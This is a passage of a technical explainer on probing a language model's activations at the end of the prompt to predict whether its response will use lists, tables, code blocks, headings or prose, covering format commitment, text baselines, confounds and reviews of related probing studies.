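# Reading a language model's choice of lists, code blocks, headings or prose before it writes

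## What does it mean for a model to commit to a format before it writes?

A chat model is a language model trained to answer requests. It can present the same information as a bulleted list, numbered steps, a table, a code block, sections under headings or plain prose. This visible form is the response's *format*, and most people don't mention it when they ask a question. Researchers can record the numbers inside a model when the prompt ends, before the response begins. They can then test whether those numbers can be used to predict the format, which would help show how far ahead the model computes what it will write.

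Take the question "How do I descale a kettle?" A model might answer it with numbered steps:

> Limescale comes off with a mild acid, and most kitchens already have one. Here is a method that works for an ordinary electric kettle:
>
> 1. Half fill the kettle with equal parts white vinegar and water.
> 2. Bring it to the boil, then leave it for twenty minutes.
> 3. Empty it, rinse it, and boil fresh water once before making tea.

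It might equally answer in prose:

> Limescale comes off with a mild acid, and most kitchens already have one. Half fill the kettle with equal parts white vinegar and water, bring it to the boil and leave it for twenty minutes. Then empty it, rinse it, and boil fresh water once before making tea.

The versions give the same advice and share their first thirteen words. The difference in format becomes visible at the first *format marker*, which here is the "1." at the start of a line and in other responses might be a hyphen, a "#", a table bar or three backticks. In the numbered version, the marker comes after twenty-four words. Real responses often have some prose before the first marker too. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin et al., 2025) reproduces a ChatGPT answer that opens "Sure! Here's a simple guide to cooking a juicy salmon fillet:", and OpenAI's Model Spec (2025),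 a document on how its models should behave, includes a sample answer with two sentences before step one.

### From the prompt to the first word

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it, and the model computes again. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the probability of the whole response is therefore a product of single steps:

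$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In *greedy decoding*, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt produces the same response every time. It can instead use *sampling*, which draws each token at random according to the probabilities. Settings such as temperature make unlikely tokens more or less likely to be drawn. With sampling, the kettle question can produce steps on one run and prose on the next.

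A language model represents each token as a long vector of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. The running sum is the *residual stream*. An *activation* is the vector for one token at one layer, which *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) writes as $h_i^\ell$ for position $i$ and layer $\ell$. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the newest position to compute the probabilities for the next token. *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* (2025) writes this as $\text{softmax}(hW)$, where the matrix $W$ turns the vector into one score for each possible next token and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

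The vector at the newest position only has to determine the next token. It doesn't have to carry information about a "1." thirty tokens away, because the model can use information from earlier positions when it reaches that point. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that the vector encodes the format, so if it does, that is a finding about the model.

Software also wraps the question in a *chat template*, a set of fixed tokens that mark the system, user and assistant turns, before the model receives it. The system turn holds the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions, which users don't normally see. (Anthropic publishes current and past system prompts for its Claude apps, as Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*.) The template closes with tokens that open the assistant's turn, so the *end of the prompt*,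 the last input token before generation starts, is usually part of the template and not the question mark after "kettle". For the Qwen2.5 models, it is a line break after the word "assistant". That line break is the same in every conversation, so any difference in its activation between prompts must come from the tokens before it. DeepSeek-R1 is a harder case because its template ends by opening a section for reasoning, so the visible answer, and any marker in it, may come long after the end of the prompt.

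A *base model* has learned only to continue text. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model trained further to answer requests. Given only the kettle question, a base model may well continue with a second question, as if writing a list of FAQs. Free use of formatting seems mostly limited to tuned models. Sun and colleagues stripped responses down to their formatting elements and trained a classifier to identify which of four models had produced each one. It was right 77.7% of the time for instruction-tuned models and 38.5% for base models, against 25% by chance. They suggest that base models mostly write plain text. The comparison is not quite equal, because the tuned models were answering chat prompts and the base models were continuing web pages.

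A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for format, researchers run the model on many prompts, record the activation at a chosen token and layer, and label each prompt with the format of the response that followed. They then fit the probe to those labels without changing the model's weights. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the activation contains information about the format that a simple function can extract. How impressive this is depends on how well a predictor could do without the activations.

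### Format commitment

"The model has committed to a list" sounds like a report of an inner event. It is safer to begin with behaviour. Let $g$ be a rule that assigns a format to any finished response. The probability of a format $f$ given a prompt is the total probability of all the responses that have it:

$$p(f \mid x) = \sum_{y \,:\, g(y) = f} p(y \mid x)$$

*Format commitment* is the degree to which one format dominates this distribution. The simplest measure is the largest probability, $\max_f p(f \mid x)$. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so in practice we estimate the probabilities by sampling many responses and counting how often each format appears.

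Suppose that twenty samples for the kettle question contain nineteen lists, and twenty samples for "What helps with limescale?" contain eleven. The estimated commitments are 0.95 and 0.55. With so few samples, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 0.76 to 0.99 for the kettle question and 0.34 to 0.74 for the limescale question, so lists may not even be the majority for the latter. But the two prompts clearly differ in commitment, and a researcher who drew one response from each would most likely have labelled both "list" and missed the difference.

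The difference also limits how accurate any probe can be. If the true probability of a list is 0.55, a predictor that knew this exactly would still guess the format of a single sampled response correctly only 55% of the time. A low score on such prompts may mean that the format was still open rather than that the probe failed to find it.

Greedy decoding hides how committed a model is to a format, because every prompt then has exactly one response and looks fully committed. *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took its labels from greedy responses, and its work on response length is among the closest to the format question. The paper proposes averaging over, for example, ten samples, or training probes to predict a whole distribution, but leaves both to later work. The greedy response also may not have the most probable format. If the opening word "Limescale"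 has probability 0.4 and always leads to prose, while three other openings have probability 0.2 each and always lead to steps, greedy decoding gives prose every time even though sampling gives steps in 60% of cases.

One can compute the same probability from any point in the text by conditioning on whatever part of the response has been written. After "Here is a method that works for an ordinary electric kettle:" the probability of steps will be close to one, even though no list marker has appeared. A probe at the end of the prompt that seems to have detected a list may therefore have detected only that the next words are a stock opening, such as "Sure! Here's a simple guide". Dong and colleagues guard against the simplest form of this error by requiring that the first token of the response does not determine the property they study.

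High commitment does not show that the model has stored a decision. The model could write a list nineteen times in twenty because nearly every likely opening leads into one, even if it does not represent "list" at the end of the prompt. Conversely, Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice*, a framework for studying what models represent about options they have yet to take, that a measurement made before the output does not necessarily come before the commitment. The model may have settled on a format while processing the user's words, well before the template's final line break.

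### Predictable, readable, used

Three claims about format tend to run together in discussion, and each needs its own evidence.

The format may be *predictable from the prompt*. Anyone who has used a chat model will guess, without access to the model's internals, that "How do I descale a kettle?" leads to a list of steps.

The format may be *readable in the activations*, meaning that a probe can recover it. For a deterministic model the input fixes the activations, so, as Sion notes, they cannot hold information that the input lacks. A probe can show that the model has already done some of the processing that turns a question about kettles into something that separates lists from prose. To show this, the probe has to do better than a *text baseline*, a predictor that sees only the prompt's wording or metadata, and a weak baseline makes this look easier than it is. *Operational Proto-Introspection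 in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives an example that concerns correctness rather than format. A probe read a model's hidden states 48 tokens into its reasoning and predicted whether the eventual answer would be right. Simple surface features of the text scored 0.515, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and adding the hidden states raised the score by 0.243. But a separate language model fine-tuned to read the same visible text scored 0.770, level with the probe.

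The model may also *use the readable signal* to produce the format. Testing this requires changing the signal and checking whether the format changes with it, because a signal can be read accurately and still play no part in what the model writes next.

One experiment in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) bears on all three claims. Models received a system prompt and a user message with incompatible demands, such as JSON (a structured data notation) against plain text, or a bulleted against a numbered list; other conflicts concerned language, tone or word choice. On Llama-3.1-8B, the outcome was largely predictable: a classifier that saw only which demands were in conflict, how each was phrased and which side made which demand predicted the winner with 0.80 balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the two outcomes). A probe at the end of the prompt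 reached 0.97, so the outcome was also readable there, beyond what those labels explain, though a stronger baseline would also have seen the text of the task. But a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to whether adding its direction to the model's activations during generation would change the outcome. The direction that best separated the outcomes moved the share of coherent responses that followed the system prompt only from 0.132 to 0.156, while an average of four separate probes moved it to 0.530.

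A model can also use the information that a probe reads from its activations. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) fed models sequences from simple random processes with hidden states. They then used a probe to decode from the activations the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. When they intervened on the part of the activations that the probe had picked out, the models' predictions stayed about as good as before, whereas control interventions made them substantially worse. The same might be true of format, but showing it would take a similar experiment.

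Sion points out that a probe's failure to detect information is evidence only about that probe and the data it ran on, and does not show that the information is absent from the model.

### Requested formats and free choices

A *requested format* is one that the prompt names. In a *free choice*, the prompt names no format, and the model produces steps or prose anyway. Balp-Straffon and colleagues set up conflicts between requested formats, and their probe predicted which of two instructions the model would follow. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) also concerns whether a model follows instructions. It describes probes on the input tokens that give early warning when a model is going to break a format it was told to use.

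The line between a format the prompt requests and one the model chooses is not always sharp, because the system prompt is part of the prompt. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares the instructions for two successive Claude models. The earlier version told Claude to answer simple questions in prose unless the person asked for something else, which comes close to requesting prose for a question about descaling a kettle. The later one allows lists when the content is "multifaceted enough that they help with clarity", and leaves the model to decide whether descaling a kettle qualifies. OpenAI makes Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and tables, the default for its models "unless otherwise specified", which leaves nearly every format open. Its models also receive a system message when they are in voice mode, which can make a table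 a bad choice even if it doesn't mention format.

Requested formats are easier to study than freely chosen ones. A researcher can write thousands of prompts that ask for bullets and thousands that ask for numbers, balance them exactly, and check the responses with a few lines of code. But a probe's success on these prompts shows little, because an activation that distinguishes a prompt containing "bulleted" from one containing "numbered" may reflect only that word. When the model chooses the format freely, the prompt contains no such word. If a probe still recovers the format and beats a good text baseline, the model has computed something about the format of its answer that the prompt did not state. Free choice is also what people encounter in ordinary use. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) records the common observation among developers that chat models use bullet points for casual questions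 and add bold headings that nobody wanted.

Commitment is hard to study when the model chooses a format freely, because format correlates with subject matter. Recipes and repairs attract numbered steps and programming questions attract code blocks, so a probe that has learned to recognise cooking will look as if it had learned to recognise lists. The prompts with the strongest commitment are probably mostly ones whose wording predicts the format. Where the wording predicts little, commitment is likely to be weaker, and then even a perfect probe cannot score well on single responses. The informative prompts ask similar things in similar words, but the model almost always answers one with a list and almost always answers another in prose. Finding enough of them requires sampling each candidate prompt many times, which takes more work than adding "use bullet points" to the end of a question.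 That may be part of why so much of the evidence concerns explicit format requests.

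## How is a format probe built, and what must it beat?

A format probe starts with prompts that leave the format open. Researchers can take these from logs of real conversations and drop any that contain "list", "table", "step by step" or a similar request. A word search will miss subtler hints, such as "What are the five main causes of limescale?", which names no format but strongly suggests a list. No clear rule covers such cases, so it is sensible to flag them and report results with and without them. The system prompt should stay the same throughout, because it can also contain format instructions.

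The model then writes several responses to each prompt, at the temperature its users normally get. The token limit must be high enough for the responses to finish, because a lower one can cut off a table or code block near the end. Such cutoffs can badly distort labels. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 60.6% of answers to a set of grade-school maths problems counted as correct with a 224-token limit. With a 448-token limit, 94.2% of the answers that the parser could read were correct.

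### Labelling the responses

Sun and colleagues counted six kinds of Markdown in each response: bold, italics, headers, enumerations, bullet points and code blocks. The last four correspond to formats, while bold and italics only add emphasis. A format study also has to count tables.

A Markdown parser labels formats more reliably than a search for hyphens and hashes. It turns the response into a tree of blocks, so a comment in a Python script, which also starts with "#", is labeled as code, not as a heading. The usual specification is CommonMark, which doesn't define tables, so the parser needs an extension for those. Even a correct parser will mislabel some responses, because models write faulty Markdown. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of such faults, cites bug reports about nested code blocks in products from Microsoft, OpenAI and Open WebUI. For example, a model may put a whole README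 file inside a code block when the README contains a code block of its own. The three backticks that should end the inner block then end the outer one instead. The parser treats the rest of the README as ordinary Markdown, so a response meant as one code block is labeled as a mix of code, headings and lists.

Many responses mix formats for good reason. A guide to installing a printer may have headings, numbered steps under each heading and a code block in step three. Recording every format in a response preserves this mix. For analyses that need a single label, researchers can also record the dominant format, such as the one that covers the most lines, as long as they decide how to choose it before they look at any probe scores.

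They should also record how many tokens come before the first marker. If a response opens with a table bar, a probe that predicts "table" may only be detecting the next token, which the final activation has to encode anyway. Predicting a list whose first marker is thirty tokens away is harder and more interesting, and an average over both kinds of response hides the difference.

### Fitting the probe

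To get the activations, the model reads each prompt once, inside its chat template, and generates nothing. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probes for the abilities a query calls for, does this and keeps the last token's vector from every layer. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector, so this comes to 92,160 numbers per prompt. The last token is not always the best one to read. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* tries several of the final tokens in the template and picks one by cross-validation (fitting the probe on part of the training data and scoring it on the rest, in rotation).

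The probe turns an activation $h$ into one probability per format:

$$q(h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $W$ has one row of weights for each format and $b$ has one constant for each. With six formats and 2,560 dimensions, the probe has 15,366 weights. Fitting means choosing the weights that minimise

$$-\sum_i \sum_f \hat p(f \mid x_i)\,\log q_f(h_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

where $\hat p(f \mid x_i)$ is the share of sampled responses to prompt $x_i$ that had format $f$. The first term is small when the probe's probabilities match those shares. The second discourages large weights, which would let the probe fit accidents of the training set. Using shares as targets means that a prompt with eleven lists in twenty samples doesn't count as a plain "list". *LLMs Encode Their Failures* does something similar for correctness when it trains probes on a model's expected success rate. If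 researchers keep several labels per response, the shares no longer add up to one, and each format needs its own yes-or-no probe in place of the softmax.

The number of prompts a probe needs depends on the property it detects. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained a probe to tell ten emotions apart, and its accuracy rose from 58.7% with 80 examples per emotion to 63.2% with 240. Going from 240 to 320 added only 0.4 points. A format probe might level off at a similar size, but checking this would require measuring its accuracy at several training-set sizes.

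The split between training and test data matters more than the choice of classifier. All twenty responses to a prompt share one end-of-prompt activation, because they have not yet diverged. If sixteen of them go into training and four into the test set, the probe is tested on a vector it was trained on and can score well by memorizing that prompt's usual format. *Operational Proto-Introspection* reports that a similar mistake, randomly splitting rows that came from the same items, inflated results in earlier work on the same model. All responses to a prompt must therefore stay on one side of the split, and prompts on the same topic should too. A probe trained on questions about descaling a kettle will do well on questions about descaling a coffee machine, so legal or travel questions are a better test of whether it has learned anything about lists.

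Choosing the layer can also leak information from the test set. With 36 layers and five candidate tokens there are 180 probes, and the best of them will look good partly by luck. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer within each training set and scoring the chosen probe once on held-out data. Over 50 random splits, this procedure chose layer 30 sixteen times, layer 29 thirteen times and layer 33 eight times. A claim that one layer is best for format would be somewhat doubtful unless that layer was chosen more consistently than this.

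### Easy to read, not new

Because the prompt fixes the activation, the activation can't hold information that the prompt lacks. A standard theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes this exact. For a prompt $X$, its activation $H$ and the format $F$ of the response,

$$I(F; H) \le I(F; X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, credits Pimentel and colleagues with applying this point to probes in 2020.

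A good enough text classifier can always match the probe, because the language model and the probe together are a text classifier that takes a prompt and predicts a format. When a probe "beats text", it beats a text classifier of a certain power, such as one that counts words, and shows that the format is easier to read from the activation than from those counts. Sion therefore treats baselines that try to reconstruct the answer from the input as part of what the claim means.

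In practice, the same prompt can produce slightly different activations, because software processes prompts in batches and the batch size changes how the hardware rounds its sums. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured this effect on 768 probes across three models. Changing the batch size and numerical precision altered only 0.076% of individual verdicts at the last prompt token. Generated text was far less stable. In a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size altered the first greedy token for 2.1% of inputs, and by token 20 the two runs differed for 25%. Rounding is therefore a small problem for activations but a larger one for labels based on a single greedy response. Sampling many responses also helps with this.

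### The best possible score

On any one prompt, even a perfect predictor is right only as often as the model's most common format appears. Over $N$ prompts, therefore,

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_f \, p(f \mid x_i)$$

This is the average commitment of the model over the prompts. Take three prompts and two formats, lists and prose:

| Prompt | Share of lists | Best guess | Probability that it is right |
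|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | list | 0.95 |
| B | 0.60 | list | 0.60 |
| C | 0.50 | either | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.68 | | 0.68 |

On these prompts, a perfect probe would score 0.68, the same as always guessing "list", so accuracy on single responses can't show that a probe has learned anything.

Garg calls the score that simple inputs already allow the *floor*, the score that the full input allows the *ceiling*, and the gap between them the *headroom*. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that a probe recovers:

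$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

With prompts A, B and C, the headroom is zero and $U$ is undefined. Replacing C with a prompt that produces lists only 5% of the time raises the ceiling to 0.83 and lowers the score for always saying "list" to 0.53. A useful test set needs some prompts on which the model reliably writes lists and some on which it reliably avoids them.

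Balanced accuracy, which gives lists and prose equal weight, can also leave a probe more room to beat the baseline. The best rule for A, B and C is then to guess "list" for A and "prose" for the other two, even though B more often gives a list, because B and C produce nearly all the prose. This rule correctly identifies 46% of the lists and 95% of the prose, for a balanced accuracy of 0.71, against 0.50 for always guessing "list". Another option is to score the probe's probabilities with log loss, the average of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability given to the format that appeared. Log loss is 0.52 for a probe that outputs the exact share for each of A, B and C, and 0.62 for one that always outputs their average. Lower is better, so log loss rewards a probe for separating A from C, as a study of commitment requires.

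Researchers have to estimate the ceiling from samples, and the share of the most common format in those samples tends to be too high. If a prompt gives lists exactly half the time, twenty samples will rarely split ten and ten, so the larger share averages about 0.59. One remedy is to find the most common format in half of the samples and measure its share in the other half. On average, this estimate is either correct or too low, because the most common format in a small sample is sometimes not the most common overall.

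The ceiling matters most when a study compares probe scores between models or system prompts. Garg trained small transformers on a statistical task with a known ceiling and then moved them to noisier data. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the probe recovered 82% of the headroom, against 78% before, so the lower score was not evidence of a worse representation. Likewise, a format probe may score lower on a base model because that model's formats are harder to predict from anything.

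### What each baseline catches

The majority-class baseline always predicts the most common format. If 70% of responses are lists, it scores 70%, so a probe with 72% accuracy is barely better. Using balanced accuracy lowers the baseline to 50% for two formats or 17% for six, which mostly solves the problem.

Comparing a format probe with a text classifier shows whether the probe has only learned which words go with which format. The usual classifier is TF-IDF with logistic regression. It counts how often each word occurs in a prompt, scales down the counts of words that occur in most prompts, and learns one weight per word. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared probes for unsafe requests with four text classifiers, using the same training and test splits. One classifier used single words, one used single words and adjacent pairs,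 one used runs of three to five characters, and one used only the number of characters. The classifier that used runs of characters did best, so it became the baseline. Trying several classifiers and keeping the strongest is good practice, because a researcher who wants the probe to do better has little reason to tune the baseline.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) requires a probe to beat both the majority class and a text classifier before it counts as evidence of information inside the model. The text classifier's features include the number of digits and capitalised words and whether the question ends in a question mark. Similar features could predict format well, since "How do I" and "Why does" probably separate steps from prose quite well on their own. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used a similar baseline, a classifier given only the type and phrasing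 of each demand.

The advantage of activations over text varies a lot. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found a clear gain for sentiment, where classifiers built on activations reached an AUC of 0.97 against 0.83 for TF-IDF. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Word counts handle phrases such as "not bad" poorly. In *From Encoding to Generation*, the emotion probe reached 63.6% and TF-IDF 54.6%, where chance was 10%, so the words alone accounted for most of the probe's gain over chance. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies whether a model will intervene or abstain, found that probes beat TF-IDF only modestly before the model began to reason and substantially afterwards. If format behaves the same way, a probe at the end of the prompt will have difficulty beating a text classifier.

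Word counts are also a weak baseline. A stricter one applies the same kind of probe to a different model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a probe on the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model to predict which of two ways the model would respond, with a balanced accuracy of 0.866. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on the activations of a one-billion-parameter model that had never produced those responses. The small model could only have represented the prompt, so much of the larger model's score may come from the prompt as well. The gap between the two scores is harder to interpret, because the larger model may represent the prompt in more detail. Comparing two models of similar size that format their responses differently would test for format more cleanly.

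Prompt length should be checked separately because it is easy to overlook. A long, detailed question may draw a long, structured answer, and activations could easily encode length because it is a single number.

Researchers test the procedure itself by shuffling the labels. They randomly reassign the format shares among prompts and retrain the probe, which should then score at chance. In *From Encoding to Generation*, the shuffled probe scored 10.6%, about as expected. In *Operational Proto-Introspection*, probes that ranked candidate answers scored between 0.33 and 0.42 on shuffled labels, although chance was 0.28, and the author could not explain why. Each real probe then had to beat its own shuffled version. A single shuffle doesn't show how much chance scores vary, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* ran 200 shuffles, and the real probe beat all of them from layer 16 onward. All the labels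 for a prompt should move together, because shuffling those of individual responses would pull every prompt towards the same mixture of formats and make chance results look less variable than they are.

Passing this test doesn't rule out topic as a confound. A probe that detects only the topic will easily beat its shuffled versions, because shuffling also breaks the link between format and topic.

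Next-token probabilities can indicate the format of a response that opens with a marker, or with a phrase like "Here are the steps". But a classifier trained on the model's scores for every possible next token would have essentially the same information as a probe on the last layer's vector. The model computes those scores from that vector by a linear map, and with 2,560 numbers in the vector and over 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary, one could normally solve for the vector from the scores. A fair baseline has to use less information, such as the first token of the response or the total probability of all format-marker tokens. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* claims that hidden states predict behaviours that nobody could infer from the next token alone. A format probe can support the same claim if it still works on responses that begin with the same ordinary word and only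 later split into lists and prose.

Response length is a different kind of rival explanation, because nobody knows it when the prompt ends. *MDEval* (2025) notes that GPT-4o uses headings and lists without being asked and that they make long responses easier to read. If lists tend to appear in long answers, a probe might be detecting how long the answer will be rather than its format. One check is to compare lists and prose of similar length. Another is to test whether a probe trained to predict length separates the formats just as well. Neither check is perfect, because a list can itself make an answer longer, so removing every trace of length may also remove part of the format signal.

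### Where controls changed the conclusion

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, report the largest drop in probe accuracy. In their title, "format" means the form of the question, such as the number of answer options, and not the form of the response. They gave Qwen3-14B 750 questions, 250 each from a deductive, an inductive and an abductive (inference to the best explanation) benchmark. A probe at the last input token identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. They then *residualised* the activations, which means they used linear regression to predict each activation from the source dataset, the number of options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. The probe scored about 33.5% on what remained, compared with 33.3% for chance.

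The drop to chance accuracy was close to guaranteed and would have happened even if Qwen represented the three types of reasoning perfectly. Every deductive question came from one dataset, every inductive question from another and every abductive question from a third, so the source was identical to the label. Subtracting what the source predicts therefore gives all three classes almost the same average activation. When classes are balanced and their averages are equal, a logistic regression fits its training data best by setting all its weights to zero. The authors acknowledge that the procedure may remove real signal, and they leave a version without the source variable to future work. Another of their results is puzzling, because a classifier that saw only the number of options scored 33.3%, when it should have reached about 67% given that only the abductive questions had two options.

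A second probe also predicted the source dataset with 100% accuracy, and with labels like these nothing could separate "deductive" from "comes from the deductive benchmark". A format study has the same problem if it takes its list prompts from a recipe site and its code-block prompts from a programming forum. Regression cannot correct this afterwards, so prompts with different formats have to come from the same sources.

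Earlier work trained probes to detect whether a model is facing a test or an ordinary user. Tests tend to have lettered options and fixed templates, so these labels were correlated with format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated the two. Devbunova had another model rewrite ordinary user requests as benchmark questions, and collected conversational prompts from a test dataset. This gave four groups, one for each combination of context and format.

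A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions against ordinary chat, labelled 94.5% of the rewritten user requests as tests, but none of the conversational test prompts. It had learned to recognise the layout. Prompt length couldn't explain this, because the two training groups had matched lengths. When Devbunova trained a probe on all four groups, it wrongly flagged only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and identified all the conversational test prompts. However, every user request in the study came from one collection of chats and every test prompt came from elsewhere, so the new probe may have learned to recognise that collection.

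The same design works for response format, controlling for topic instead of layout. Researchers would need cooking questions that the model answers in prose and others that it answers with steps, and the same for programming, travel and other topics. If they use another model to rewrite prompts to fill the gaps, they should check the rewrites for stray text. Some of Devbunova's rewrites contained stray answers, and removing these raised the share that the usual probe labelled as tests from 55–70% to about 95%.

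Garg gives an example of probes that beat a text classifier on a new topic. Earlier work had claimed that language models represent whether a statement is true. For statements that compare two numbers, a classifier that saw only the wording scored 0.97 to 0.99, so probes trained and tested on those statements were weak evidence for the claim. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the classifier scored 0.49, which is chance level, and the probes scored 0.97. For claims that models represent their users' age, gender, education and social class, the text classifier scored 0.92 to 0.98 and the probes 0.94 to 0.98. The role-played conversations in that study had been written to reveal these attributes, so the results could not show whether models represent them.

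Di Cicco's probe used Qwen3-4B's activations at the last prompt token, before the model wrote any code, to predict whether the code would pass its tests. On 444 programming tasks, it reached an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, and more flexible models of length did no better. After Di Cicco regressed prompt length out of the activations, the probe still reached 0.842. The regression was a fair control here because length and correctness were related but far from identical.

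Still, prompt length is a weak baseline. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and the paper has no difficulty baseline and no text classifier. A predictor that used the difficulty rating or the vocabulary of hard problems might have come much closer to 0.881. The result shows that the signal is more than prompt length, but not that the model has computed something about its own code that a reader couldn't guess from the task.

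*Operational Proto-Introspection* shows that a probe can beat one baseline and only match others. Its probe on the first tokens of reasoning beat TF-IDF by 0.758 to 0.641, but the fine-tuned text reader matched the probe. On a new set of questions, a baseline for difficulty also came close. It used the model's token probabilities and six facts about each question, such as the depth of the proof, and scored 0.681 to the probe's 0.683. Combining the two raised the score to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the activations may have added nothing.

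The study also held difficulty fixed by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, and TF-IDF did so in 75%. A probe that reads the end of the prompt can't be tested this way, because two responses to the same prompt share the same activation there. The closest substitute is a pair of prompts with similar wording but different usual formats, perhaps "How do I descale a kettle?" and "How does descaling a kettle work?" The researcher can then measure how often the probe gives the higher list probability to the prompt that usually gets a list. Chance is 50%. Counting a pair as correct only if both guesses are right is riskier, because chance looks like 25% but can be as high as 50%, as Sion found in a similar design. A probe that always guesses one list and one prose response per pair would score 50% even if it assigned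 them at random.

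## What can be decoded about a response's form at the end of the prompt?

Nobody appears to have published this comparison, and no study on arXiv appears to have trained an end-of-prompt probe on a model's free choice among lists, tables, code blocks, headings and prose. Researchers have mostly probed that position for the length of the coming response, its subject, and whether it will obey a format request. Their results show what kinds of information the activations contain before the first word, but conclusions about the model's choice of format have to be inferred from them.

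*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* comes closest to answering this question. It tested two instructions, one to answer in exactly three bullet points and one to answer in JSON with fixed fields, on questions from three datasets. A linear probe on the last input token predicted whether the model's answer would comply. The probe made a prediction only when its confidence passed a threshold, set on separate data so that 90% of its predictions would be right. For JSON, the harder of the two formats, its confidence never passed the threshold on one dataset. On the other two, the probe made predictions for at least 8% of the questions and was right at least 84% of the time.

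The prompt specified the format here, and the probe predicted only whether the model would follow it. A one-word answer is hard to stretch over three bullets, so the probe may have detected questions that didn't suit the requested format. How impressive 84% is also depends on how often the model complied overall. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probe also concerned requested formats.

### Length and number of steps

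Most ordinary requests don't say how long the answer should be, so length is closer to a free choice. Dong and colleagues probed for it along with five other properties:

| Property | Source of the prompts | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | UltraChat, AlpacaEval | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K, MATH | Number of steps in a maths solution |
| Character choice | TinyStories, ROCStories | Which of four animals enters a story |
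| Multiple-choice answer | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA | Which option the model names after explaining |
| Answer confidence | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge | Whether the chosen option is correct |
| Factual consistency | CREAK, FEVER | Whether the model's verdict on a claim is correct |

The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, which can fit relationships that a linear probe misses. The team trained them on four base models of seven or eight billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2) and on the instruction-tuned version of each. The predicted lengths and step counts were close to the true ones in the tuned models, and the correlation was weaker but still positive in the base models. For the other four properties, the probes beat random guessing in both kinds of model. The team tried up to 1,024 hidden units, but the length and step probes stopped improving at about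 16. This suggests that the relationship they fitted was probably fairly simple.

The team also tested probes across datasets, for example by training on GSM8K and testing on MATH. The predictions still correlated strongly with the true values but were less accurate. This could happen if a probe ranks responses correctly from short to long but misjudges the typical length in the new dataset.

Length and step count were easiest to decode from the middle layers and somewhat harder from the last ones. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), which also predicts length from the last prompt token, finds the best layer about halfway up in all three of its models. The animal and the multiple-choice option were easiest to decode from later layers, while correctness was about equally decodable everywhere after the first few. Larger models gave better results within each of the four model families (1.5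 to 72 billion parameters), but this pattern did not hold between families.

Dong and colleagues then tracked the probes' accuracy on two of the properties, the animal and the correctness of the answer, through the response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overview, then works token by token, and finally has enough context to make the outcome clear. The training data may instead explain the pattern. The team added examples by cutting responses off some tokens before the animal's name or the chosen option. If most cuts fell close to that point, the probes had many training examples from both ends of the response and few from the middle, where they did worst. The test did not cover length or step count.

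The probes also predicted length far better than the models did when asked. Base models' estimates of their own token counts barely correlated with the real counts, and tuned models' estimates were only slightly better. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that the activations encode more than the model can report. But each probe was trained on many examples labelled with its model's token counts, and the models had no such training, which may explain most of the gap.

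Two details in the paper's appendix limit what the results mean for format. For the maths task, the team prompted the tuned models to give a step-by-step solution "starting with 'Step 1:'" and counted the step markers, so the probe predicted only the number of steps in a format the prompt had already requested. The dataset also combined end-of-prompt activations with extra examples from cut-off responses, so the main scores may partly reflect tokens inside the response.

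The larger problem is that the study has no text baseline. It compares its classifiers with random guessing, which is easy to beat because a request for an essay obviously needs a longer answer than a request for a capital city. A reader could also estimate how many steps a maths problem needs from its wording, without seeing any activations.

### How much of the length signal is in the wording?

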